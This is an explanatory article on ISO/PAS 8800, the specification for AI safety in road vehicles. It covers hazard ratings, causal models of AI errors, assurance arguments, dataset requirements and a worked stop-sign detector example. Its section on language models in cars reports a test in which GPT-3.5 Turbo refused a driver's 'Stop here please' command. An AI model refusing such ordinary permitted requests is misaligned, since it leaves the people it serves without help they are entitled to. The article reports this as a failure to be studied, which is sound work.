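# ISO/PAS 8800:2024, the specification for safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles

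## What is ISO/PAS 8800, and which AI failures does it add to existing car safety standards?

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safe use of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It gives carmakers and their suppliers a framework for arguing that an AI system, such as a camera-based pedestrian detector, poses no unreasonable risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in December 2024 under the title *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken.

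ISO/PAS 8800 mainly adds an explanation of how a trained model can be wrong even when the code and chip have no faults, because of gaps in its data, choices in its design or omissions in its requirements. It also covers some uses of AI that ISO 21448 leaves out.

PAS stands for "publicly available specification". A PAS goes through a lighter approval process than a full International Standard, and is often a first step towards one. Anyone can buy ISO/PAS 8800 for 227 Swiss francs. Following it is voluntary, as with ISO documents generally, although national regulations can refer to them.

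Work on the specification began on 10 September 2021 and took a little over three years. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards institute's page on the project, gives the start date and places the work in a working group of ISO/TC 22/SC 32, the subcommittee responsible for vehicle electronics. Two weeks later, ISO (2021) submitted a description of the project to the UN working party on automated vehicles. The original proposal, still available on the British standards body's site as BSI's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, aimed to fill gaps in ISO 26262 on the safe implementation of AI components and to extend material already in the annexes of ISO 21448. Voting on ISO's final draft ran from 21 August to 16 October 2024, and the committee has since begun to turn the specification into a series of International Standards, starting with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety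 — Part 1*.

### The two standards underneath

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions. Some malfunctions are random hardware failures, such as a lidar's photodetector losing sensitivity. Others are systematic, meaning that a mistake in the design or software causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of faults in a car's outward-facing sensors, classifies firmware crashes and out-of-order data packets as systematic.

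The standard sets how much rigour a safety requirement needs by means of a grade, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. To find the grade, engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause at the level of the whole vehicle and rate each event on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set the scales out as follows:

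- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure, the probability of being in the situation where the malfunction would matter, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A 36-cell table then converts the three ratings into a grade based on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower gives QM, for "quality management", which means that the event needs no ASIL and normal quality processes are enough.

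Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm apply this to a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their example, the feature switches on by mistake on an ordinary road near a motorway, and the car hits another vehicle from the side. They rate the injuries as severe but probably survivable (S2), the exposure as low (E2) and the event as normally controllable (C2). The total is 6, which gives a grade of QM. If they had rated the car as difficult to control (C3), the total would have been 7 and the grade ASIL A.

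ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Its central concept is the functional insufficiency, which comes in two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which describes a method for analysing such hazards, gives the example of a braking level too weak for the scenario. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera that cannot pick out objects in fog. Either can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, meaning a particular circumstance on the road, turns it into hazardous behaviour.

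ISO 21448 also rates risk differently, using severity and controllability but not exposure. In the motorway example both ratings are above zero, so Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that ISO 21448 calls for further assessment of the remaining risk, even though the same event was rated only QM under ISO 26262.

Which standard applies depends on the cause of a problem, not its symptom. A blurred image can come from a failing sensor, which ISO 26262 covers, or from spray on the road, which ISO 21448 covers. Some problems have both kinds of cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* mentions a cracked lens that lets moisture in, so that a hardware fault and the weather degrade the image together.

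### Why a trained model fits neither neatly

A neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images may miss someone in a long dark coat at dusk, even when its code runs as intended and the chip computes correctly. This miss is not a malfunction in the usual sense of ISO 26262, so *STEAM & MoSAFE* judges that the standard covers such functional insufficiencies of AI components too little.

The deeper problem is that engineers have no complete specification to test against. With conventional software, they write down what a component must do and under which assumptions, then check that it does so. Nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like in every posture and light, which is a large part of the reason for using machine learning. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that the assumptions therefore move out of the written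 specification and become implicit in the training data and the network's architecture. Engineers cannot recover them by reading the finished model, because a neural network is a very large set of numerical weights. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither inspection nor formal methods can establish whether most such models meet their safety requirements.

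Checking the parts in advance doesn't solve this problem. Developers often build a perception system by taking a general-purpose network and training it further on the task at hand. That training changes the weights, so, as Ullrich and colleagues note, any proof or validation of the original network no longer applies.

ISO 21448 comes closer. A missed pedestrian is a performance insufficiency, and AI components fall within that standard's scope. It even has some material on machine learning in an annex. But it was not a guide to building models. Neither it nor ISO 26262 deals with the specific malfunctions and development process of machine learning, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025). (UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, sells training on the new specification, so it has an interest in the gap being wide.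 The proposal of 2021 named gaps in ISO 26262 too.)

### What the specification covers

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related systems that use AI in electrical or electronic equipment on series-production road vehicles. It excludes mopeds and does not address equipment unique to special vehicles, such as controls for drivers with disabilities. It focuses on machine learning but, according to its introduction, is not limited to any particular method or vehicle function. It does not cover techniques such as deep neural networks in detail.

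The AI may perform the function itself, as a pedestrian detector does, or serve as a safety mechanism, for instance by checking another component for implausible output. ISO/PAS 8800 applies if engineers can foreseeably allocate safety requirements to the AI. For some simple AI technologies, ISO accepts that ISO 26262 alone is enough.

A roadside camera that uses AI to detect objects and report them to passing cars can affect safety directly. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the car's interaction with such a camera, but not how the camera's makers develop its AI. It also excludes guidelines for software tools that use AI, as well as hazard analysis, which engineers do at vehicle level under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The results of that analysis are passed down as safety requirements from the encompassing system, the larger vehicle system that contains the AI.

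ISO/PAS 8800 also uses "safety" in a narrow sense. It defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies, according to *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025), a set of webinar slides that reproduce parts of the paid text. The risk is of physical injury or damage to health, as in ISO 26262. The specification does not cover ethics, value alignment and other long-term concerns, which many people would consider part of AI safety. Cybersecurity is also out of scope, although developers have to consider adversarial attacks, such as a defaced stop sign, when they write requirements.

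ISO/PAS 8800 covers some AI systems that ISO 21448 does not. The introduction gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its own performance. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on situational awareness, meaning a picture of the surroundings built from sensors and algorithms, and an engine control unit does not need one.

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, studied a real case of this kind, a model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging, which in extreme cases causes thermal runaway, a self-feeding rise in temperature. The estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar, so they assessed it under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448.

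ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 can apply to different parts of the same AI system. An AI system consists of AI components, at least one of which is an AI model, the trained construct that turns inputs into outputs. In this example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the model in it, but the conventional pre-processing step that cleans up the voltage signal before it reaches the model stays under ISO 26262.

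### Three sources of risk

The scope statement names three ways in which AI elements can lead to undesired behaviour of the vehicle: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. The introduction sorts the risks by the standard it extends. For malfunctions, the specification tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262, and for functional insufficiencies it extends the concepts of ISO 21448. Put together, and with a camera-based detector as illustration, that gives:

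| Source of risk | Illustration | Standard extended |
|---|---|---|
| Output insufficiency | The detector misses an animal because its training data contained none | ISO 21448 |
| Systematic error | A programming mistake in the software around the model swaps two object labels | ISO 26262 |
| Random hardware error | Radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds the model's weights | ISO 26262 |

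Most of the new material is in the top row. For random hardware faults and what the specification calls "classic" systematic faults, developers must meet the requirements of ISO 26262, according to *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote this worked example for BSI, the British standards body, and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's. The August 2024 draft listed the parts of ISO 26262 that needed tailoring for AI: Part 4 (system development), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes), but not Part 5 (hardware). The published version's introduction refers only to the ISO 26262 series as a whole.

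The qualifier "classic" is needed because a gap in a model's training is also systematic. Unlike a flipped bit, it tends to produce the same error whenever a similar situation comes up. Mickle and Nelson describe a functional insufficiency, as ISO/PAS 8800 uses the term, as a systematic safety-related error of an AI component that consists of an AI model. It differs from a software bug in its origin, which the specification's causal model describes.

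### From root cause to hazard

Clause 6.7 sets out the causal model in three parts: a cause-and-effect chain, a set of root-cause classes and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. ISO's free preview gives only the headings, but the chain and the root causes can be reconstructed fairly fully from public accounts by people who have worked with the text and from the ISO 21448 model that the causal model extends.

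In outline, a root cause in development leaves an insufficiency in the trained model. A triggering condition on the road exposes it, and the model produces a wrong output, called an AI error. If nothing downstream catches the error, the vehicle behaves hazardously. UL Solutions illustrates the chain with an animal that is missing from the training data, which this section takes to be a deer.

The story starts long before the deer. Whoever specified the dataset listed cars, cyclists, pedestrians and so on, and did not list deer, so nobody collected or labelled pictures of them. This is the root cause. Mickle and Nelson report three classes of root cause, each with its own clause in the specification:

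- Insufficiencies in the requirements (clause 9). The omission of deer from the list belongs here.
- Data-related causes (clause 11), for example a poor strategy for collecting data. If the list had included deer but the camera cars had driven only in cities, the dataset would have had the same hole for a different reason.
- Design-related causes (clause 10), for example in how developers optimise the model's parameters. A model could have had plenty of deer to learn from and still have lost the ability to detect them when engineers shrank it to fit the car's computer.

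All three would look the same to the driver, but they need different repairs. Training on more pictures of deer, for example, will not help much if the fault comes from how engineers compressed the model.

The car then goes on sale with the insufficiency. The insufficiency causes no problems for months because nothing on the car's routes exposes it, and no self-test of the electronics will reveal it.

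One evening a deer walks onto the road, and its presence is the triggering condition. The model detects no object or labels the deer as something harmless, which is the AI error. Neither the deer nor the model's response is a fault, in the sense that the same weights and the same image will always give that response.

An AI error does not always lead to a hazard. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) assumes an architecture in which a step after the machine learning model is meant to prevent, detect or compensate for its mistakes. The paper's causal model resembles the one in ISO/PAS 8800, with the same links from insufficiency through triggering input to wrong output. In the deer's case, a radar that works independently of the camera might register an obstacle and make the car brake. If it doesn't, the error passes into the encompassing system, the planning software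 doesn't slow the car, and the car drives on towards the animal. The error only then becomes hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle, which could lead to a collision.

A flipped bit in memory could have caused the same missed detection. The definition of AI safety therefore covers errors from both faults and functional insufficiencies, and the specification needs a model of their causes. ISO uses that model to derive safety requirements for the AI system and measures to reduce risk, which feed into the development lifecycle.

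The categories for classifying errors by safety impact are not in the public record. Some such classification is unavoidable, since many wrong outputs harm nobody. Hawkins's example of a model that detects stop signs suggests what it has to capture. Missing a sign in a single frame may not matter, because the camera captures many frames as the car approaches and the decision-making software can wait for more evidence before it acts. The error does matter if the model keeps missing the sign until the car is too close to stop comfortably. Detecting a stop sign that isn't there is also dangerous, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. A real sign that doesn't apply to the car's lane, such as one only for traffic leaving the motorway, can make the car brake hard while the traffic around it keeps moving.

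## How does the lifecycle lead to an argument that the AI system is safe?

Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project has to build an assurance argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI system poses no unreasonable risk. The lifecycle is the sequence of work that produces this evidence. Each project needs its own argument because the specification has no list of scores that a model must reach to count as safe. According to ISO, it is "not possible" to set detailed requirements that would bring the risk down to an acceptable level, because AI has so many uses in vehicles and the technology changes so fast.

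A single score for every car would be hard to set. A pedestrian detector that finds 99% of people might be good enough in a car that also has radar, but too weak in one that relies on the camera alone. The drawback of project-specific arguments is that two companies can follow the specification and still produce safety cases of very different strength.

The specification contains 49 binding requirements, and a company must meet all of them to claim conformity, according to *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026). The requirements that Hawkins lists are mostly about work that developers must do and choices they must justify. For example, developers must justify their choice of AI technology as capable of meeting the safety requirements.

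### The steps in order

Clause 7 has developers define a lifecycle and write a safety plan, and it supplies a reference lifecycle. This has the V shape familiar from ISO 26262: work runs down one side from requirements to individual components, and back up the other side through testing. In outline:

1. Engineers at vehicle level pass down the safety requirements that came out of their hazard analysis. The AI team refines these into AI safety requirements and defines the input space, the range of situations and data formats in which the system must work safely (clause 9).
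2. The team plans the assurance argument (clause 8). Ansys, a vendor of engineering software, describes the lifecycle as beginning with this step. An early plan shows the team which evidence it will have to collect.
3. The team chooses an AI technology, designs the system and assigns requirements to its components (clause 10).
4. It specifies, collects and checks the datasets (clause 11), and trains the model on them.
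5. It verifies the components and the assembled AI system against the AI safety requirements. It then validates the system, which means checking that it meets the requirements from vehicle level once it is part of the encompassing system (clause 12).
6. Alongside design and testing, analysts look for ways in which the system could go wrong, and for the causes (clause 13).
7. Before release, evaluators decide whether the argument is valid, first for the AI system and again after its integration into the encompassing system.
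8. The vehicle goes into operation, and developers monitor the AI system until its decommissioning (clause 14).

Clause 15 applies throughout. It concerns how far developers can trust the software frameworks and tools with which they build and train the model.

### When a test fails

Most projects will go through these steps more than once. Suppose tests show that a camera-based detector works in light fog but misses too much in heavy fog. Hawkins, who uses fog as an example, lists several responses. The team can refine the requirements, change the design or add data. It can also renegotiate what the vehicle's engineers asked for, so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

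That last option is part of a formal duty. If the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them only in part of the input space, developers must report this to the encompassing system's engineers. They must also document the known weaknesses and the conditions in which each occurs. The vehicle's engineers can then compensate, for instance by adding a radar, lowering the top speed in fog or switching the feature off.

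In the diagram that Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld adapt from clause 7, the reference lifecycle has decision points where engineers decide whether the AI system fulfils its safety requirements, whether those requirements are still valid and whether the encompassing system needs additional measures. If they find the assurance argument invalid, they go back and re-evaluate the requirements.

All this depends on the team finding the weakness. A team that never thought of deer won't include them in its tests and will have nothing to report about them, which is why the lifecycle also includes safety analysis and monitoring on the road.

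### What goes into the argument

An assurance argument starts with a claim, such as "this detector poses no unreasonable risk when the car drives on motorways". The context lists what the claim depends on, including the type of car, the roads, the camera and any assumptions, such as that a separate radar is working. The argument then breaks this claim into smaller ones, such as that the requirements are complete or that the training data covers the input space, until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it.

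Clause 8 covers the context, the categories of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and the evaluation of the finished argument. ISO's public preview shows these headings but not the categories of evidence or who must carry out the evaluation. For illustration, the evidence in Hawkins's worked example includes justifications for requirements, checks on datasets, a log of development decisions and test results. He builds the argument in five fragments, adding one as each stage of the work supplies its evidence.

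An annex gives an example of such an argument for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. In its August 2024 draft, ISO added "assurance claim points", places in the argument where its writers separately justify their confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. For instance, if a test report shows good results in fog, a reader also needs a reason to believe that the fog in the test images resembles real fog.

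*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a safety argument can look complete but still be weak. Engineers have often written safety cases last, sometimes to document decisions they had already made. By then the design is hard to change, and they may be tempted to look only for evidence in its favour. The usual notations for drawing these arguments help readers follow the logic but offer little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Testing also cannot cover every situation on the road, so many of the claims are statistical.

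Chen and colleagues, of the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, build on a method called Assurance 2.0. People writing a safety case with this method include counterarguments, or "defeaters", such as the objection that the test images contain no motorcyclists at night. They must then answer each objection or openly accept the remaining risk. This makes it harder to write a one-sided case, but it only covers objections that someone thinks of. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters remain problems.

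### Redundancy and monitoring

Part of the argument covers how the system handles errors that remain after training. Clause 10 requires measures that make the components meet their requirements, and measures that reduce the risk from the errors the components still make. Developers have to argue that these measures are effective together.

One such measure is redundancy, like the independent radar that might detect a deer the camera missed. The benefit depends on the two channels failing in different circumstances, and two copies of a network trained on the same pictures will probably miss the same deer.

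Abbaspour and colleagues work through an example for a module that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. It combines GPS, camera and radar data at least ten times a second. If one source supplies no valid data for more than 200 milliseconds, the system changes the weight it gives each one. If its combined confidence then stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, it limits the car's speed and alerts the driver to take control.

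Monitoring can also begin before the data reaches the model. In Hawkins's example, a pre-processing step can reject images that are too dark or noisy, or that come from a damaged camera, and can trigger a move to a safe state. This filter will not catch a sharp, well-lit picture of an animal that was not in the training data. For that, developers need a way to recognise inputs unlike the training data, which ISO's draft covers in its annex on measures.

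The same annex covers confidence calibration, which means adjusting a model's scores so that, for example, predictions with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. The safeguard in the hands-off example depends on calibration, because a badly calibrated model can be wrong and still score above 0.75, and then the car neither slows down nor alerts the driver.

### Safety analysis

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the safety analysis aims to detect faults and AI errors that could violate the safety requirements, analyse their causes, and support measures against them. Those measures may change the model, the data or the requirements themselves, so the analysis is another reason to repeat earlier stages of the lifecycle.

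Engineers can use established methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to its possible causes, and failure mode and effects analysis, which identifies how each part can fail and what the consequences would be. They can also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The specification devotes an annex to STPA.

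STPA treats a system as a set of control loops, in which controllers issue commands and receive feedback. It suits AI well because it can find accidents in which every part worked as designed. ISO's draft divides it into four steps. Applied to the hands-off feature, they might go as follows:

1. Define the purpose and scope of the analysis. Here, the aim is to prevent collisions while the feature is steering.
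2. Model the control structure. The feature controls the steering, the driver supervises, and a perception module supplies feedback on whether the car is still on a motorway.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. One is that the feature goes on steering after the car has left the motorway.
4. Identify causal scenarios. The GPS position may have drifted, or the training data may have contained too few exit roads.

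Abbaspour and colleagues derive a new requirement from this hazard. At least five times a second, the module must calculate its confidence that the car is in a permitted area. If that confidence falls below 0.80, the system must start alerting the driver and slowing the car within 100 milliseconds.

### After release

An assurance argument that was sound at release can become unsound when new kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, cities change their signs, or drivers use features in unexpected ways. Clause 14 therefore covers the collection of field data and what ISO calls "continual, periodic re-evaluation" of the argument. It also covers guidance for safe operation and the prevention of misuse. The public preview does not show how often the re-evaluation must happen.

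Suppose field data shows that cars keep braking late for deer. Developers evaluate the risk and decide on countermeasures. They might first restrict the feature on forest roads at night, since that is faster than building a new model. They then add pictures of deer to the dataset, retrain the model and validate it again. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the specification requires any modified AI system to be re-approved before it goes back into operation.

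Re-approval matters because retraining may make a model better at detecting deer but worse at detecting cyclists. The process can be slow; Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld cite a report that updating the safety case for a single bug fix took more than two weeks.

### Do development teams follow it?

There is little evidence so far on how companies use the specification. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld studied the question for a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, in partnership with IBM. They focused on teams that develop software in small, frequent updates, with automated building and testing. They interviewed 12 people, including safety engineers and researchers, about their practices and difficulties. Six others then evaluated the diagrams and recommendations based on those interviews.

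Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800 or had read it, but their organisations generally had no formal framework for conforming to it. The thesis suggests this is because the specification is new, voluntary and likely to change.

Interviewees described difficulties throughout the development process, several of them about timing. One said that programmers commonly write the software first and leave the hazard analysis until afterwards, which the interviewee called "reprehensible". Another thought that a safety case for each of thousands of updates "just doesn't make sense". Chen and colleagues warn about the same late paperwork, and frequent releases make it more tempting.

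The thesis attributes much of the problem to the V-shaped lifecycle being too sequential for this way of working. That seems only partly fair, since Clause 7 has a subclause on iterative development and the lifecycle contains many loops. But repeating a loop several times before a car's launch is much easier than repeating the evaluation for every update to cars already on the road. The thesis recommends conformity checkpoints within each short development cycle, fewer vehicle variants to test, and adding guidance on frequent releases to future versions of the specification.

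In the second round, all six interviewees were open to using AI tools for some of the safety work, such as collecting evidence or labelling data. None accepted full automation, mainly because a person or company has to be accountable if something goes wrong.

Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld did not observe projects or audit documents. Two thirds of the first group worked in Sweden. Because so few companies had adopted ISO/PAS 8800, they also used experience with ISO 26262 as a proxy. The interviews are reasonable evidence that adoption was low among these companies in 2026, but much weaker evidence of which parts of ISO/PAS 8800 are hard to follow.

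### Large language models in the car

The lifecycle assumes that developers can trace a model from its requirements through its data to its tests. This is difficult if they buy the model from someone else. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines proposals to let drivers control a car through a large language model, which would turn spoken requests into driving commands.

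They argue that carmakers must assure the model's behaviour in a particular vehicle, even though much of that behaviour comes from training decisions and data that only the AI company controls. Carmakers usually can't inspect the data and have limited means of changing the model.

Feakins and colleagues also consider the specification's few short sections on value alignment too thin for language models. The specification defines value alignment roughly as AI behaviour that matches human values and what people intend the system to do, but does not include it in the definition of AI safety. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the subsection headed "Alignment of intention" took up a page at most.

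They take five methods that the specification suggests and work out what each could mean for a language model:

- Adversarial testing would mean trying to provoke harmful behaviour, either in the general model or in the car.
- An ethical framework would mean a structured argument that the system is ethically acceptable.
- Value specification would mean written instructions to the model about how to behave. Nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for safety-critical use.
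- Reward modelling would mean further training on people's judgements of the model's answers. This is expensive, and usually only the AI company can do it.
- Robustness testing would mean evaluating the model on a well-defined task.

Feakins and colleagues present their own remedies as a safety argument. Carmakers would choose a model by considering both its general behaviour and its use in the car, evaluate and fine-tune it for that use, and add guardrails such as a monitor that checks its output. Feakins and colleagues mark the argument as incomplete, partly because it is unclear how such a monitor would work.

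They also tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes speech, passes it to a language model and runs the command the model selects. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, refused, while the other three selected a command to stop. In another run, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but the speech recogniser returned an empty text and the system selected a lane change to the left.

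Speed was also a problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, taking an average of 1.8 seconds to turn speech into a command. A car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 105 seconds on one command.

The models agreed with a simple keyword-based program on 57% to 70% of the commands. This agreement is a poor measure of safety, because the program itself sometimes gave odd answers. It answered "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, and all four models did the same. The experiment shows that such failures can happen, which is all the paper claims. It doesn't show how often they would happen in a current system, because it used only 30 commands and AI companies have since replaced the models.

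The stated scope of ISO/PAS 8800 addresses part of the criticism. The specification is open to any AI method, including language models. But ISO promises only the principles of "established and well-understood" classes of machine learning, and a language model that steers a car is not well understood. Developers can also deal with the failures in the experiment without a theory of human values. A refusal to stop is a wrong output like any other, so they can write a requirement and a test for it. A basic input check would have caught the empty text.

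The dependence on AI companies is harder to answer. A model that runs on an AI company's servers arguably falls under the same exclusion as the AI in a roadside camera, although ISO allows developers to use the specification as a reference where no other guidance exists. If the carmaker installs the model in the car, the specification applies in full, including its requirement for a documented lifecycle for the datasets used in development. For a general-purpose language model, most of that evidence could come only from the AI company. Without its cooperation, a carmaker would have to rely on tests of the finished model and safeguards around it, or prevent the model from controlling the car.

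## What must developers show about requirements, data and tests?

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace each AI safety requirement to its origin, link their data to those requirements, and test the system against the requirements with pass/fail criteria. Hawkins wrote the fullest public example for BSI in January 2025, using a stop-sign detector for an autonomous car on UK roads. The example is illustrative and doesn't cover every clause. Hawkins goes through the lifecycle once and assumes that other work has dealt with hardware faults.

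In the example, a camera sends frames to the AI system. The model draws a box around each sign it finds and labels the sign's type. A database then tracks the signs from frame to frame, and the decision software uses the database to decide whether the vehicle should stop.

### From missed signs to requirements

Hawkins begins with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which comes from safety analysis at vehicle level. Given how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance, engineers can work out the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. They then consider how many frames the decision software needs before it can act, and how much distance the car needs to stop comfortably from its top speed on a bad road. This leads to three requirements:

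- The model must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, the model must not report one in more than 1% of frames (on the likeliest reading).
- The system must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins doesn't give the acceptable number of misses or the arithmetic, so readers can't check whether 95% is strict enough. The specification doesn't provide them either. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it assumes that someone has already turned the vehicle's acceptable risk into target figures for the AI component.

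The second requirement, that the model "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame", is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model may falsely detect a sign in at most 1% of frames, or that it must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence. The second reading would allow any number of less confident false alarms. Even the 1% limit is loose, because at 30 frames a second it allows a false detection about every three seconds. The decision software would therefore have to ignore brief detections.

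The 95% figure has a similar weakness, as this calculation (not from Hawkins's example) shows. Suppose the model misses the sign in 5% of frames, the most the requirement allows. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses any given five frames in a row is 0.05 to the fifth power, or about 3 in 10 million. But fog lasts for many frames. If all the misses come from foggy stretches in which the model sees nothing, that chance approaches 5%, which is about 160,000 times higher, even though the model still meets the requirement.

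Consecutive missed detections matter more than isolated ones, which the car can usually cope with. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall share of frames with a detection. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses track of a stopped car ahead after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

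Whether misses occur in consecutive frames depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a template for perception safety cases, treats errors caused by falling rain as independent from frame to frame. But an error caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface will keep recurring. A per-frame requirement therefore needs either a separate justification for each condition or a second requirement that limits consecutive misses.

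ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify each refined requirement by tracing it to a vehicle-level safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Abbaspour and colleagues list other sources of requirements that the specification recommends, including safety analyses, weaknesses found during operation and "AI safety properties" such as robustness.

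They apply three such properties to their module for hands-off driving, which checks whether the car is on a permitted road. For robustness, it must lose less than 1% of its accuracy when the GPS position is off by 5 metres. For fairness, its accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. For reliability, it must be right at least 99% of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. The second reliability limit is much stricter than the first. A module that classifies the road five times a second does so 180,000 times in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors.

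### One score for three requirements

Hawkins next turns the three requirements into a single one that engineers can use in training: the model must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 on stop signs. This is a standard score for object detectors. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020), in *One Metric to Measure them All*, explain how to calculate it:

1. Compare each predicted box with the true box by dividing the area where they overlap by the total area they cover together. This ratio is called intersection over union. If it is above a set limit, often 0.5, the prediction counts as correct.
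2. Choose a confidence threshold and discard all predictions below it.
3. Calculate precision, the share of the remaining predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of real signs that the model found.
4. Repeat for other thresholds and plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision.

The "mean" is an average over all the classes of object. Here there is only one class, so it makes no difference.

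Very different detectors can have the same score. Suppose detector A finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm, while detector B finds every sign, but 10% of its detections are false. Both score 0.90 and pass, but A misses the sign in 10% of frames, twice what the first requirement allows. Oksuz and colleagues give an example of three detectors with equal scores but quite different faults.

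The score also measures false alarms poorly. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) points out that large numbers of low-confidence false detections barely change the score, even when they matter for safety. Precision also depends on how common signs are in the test images, whereas Hawkins's second requirement concerns frames that contain no sign.

Position is harder still, because the score measures overlap in the image, not metres on the road. With a limit of 0.5, a predicted box can be 29% too narrow and 29% too short and still count as correct. If the car judged distance only from the size of the box, a sign 80 metres away would seem to be 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres when the requirement allows 1.2 metres.

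Hawkins recognises that the threshold of 0.90 needs justification. He asks developers to calculate distances from the video and show that any overlap too low to meet the threshold also violates the 1.2-metre limit. But for safety, they need to show the reverse, that any error over 1.2 metres lowers the score enough to fail. The example doesn't include this analysis.

As a simple precaution, developers could use the composite score to compare models during development and test the three original requirements separately. *The missing link* goes further by proposing metrics that count only errors that could contribute to a specific hazard. Each metric is measured on images from one driving situation and one condition, such as poor light.

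A second machine-learning requirement extends the first to difficult conditions. The model must reach 0.90 in up to high levels of rain and fog, in glare from several angles, in bright and dark surroundings, with up to half of the sign hidden, and with severe damage to the sign. The example does not define "high" or "severe", which causes problems when the team tests for fog.

### The dataset lifecycle

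Clause 11 requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: requirements, design, implementation (which includes collecting and labelling), verification, validation and maintenance. Verification checks that the dataset meets its specification, for instance that every image has a label, while validation checks that the dataset suits its purpose.

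Developers must also analyse the dataset for safety, to identify its insufficiencies, their root causes and how they could violate an AI safety requirement. One method Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues recommend is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan. For stop signs, analysts might use "no" to find that the dataset has no pictures taken at night, "less" to find that it has too few partly hidden signs, and "wrong" to find that labellers have confused two types of sign.

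Dataset requirements must then specify a countermeasure for each insufficiency. They must also be traceable to the AI safety requirements, so that when a team changes a safety requirement, it can find the affected data.

The paper lists nine properties that the specification uses to assess datasets: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A dataset is incomplete if, for example, it has few images of nearby obstacles, or no night images for a car that will drive at night. It lacks independence if neighbouring frames of one video are split between the training and test data. The model is then tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on, so its test score is too high.

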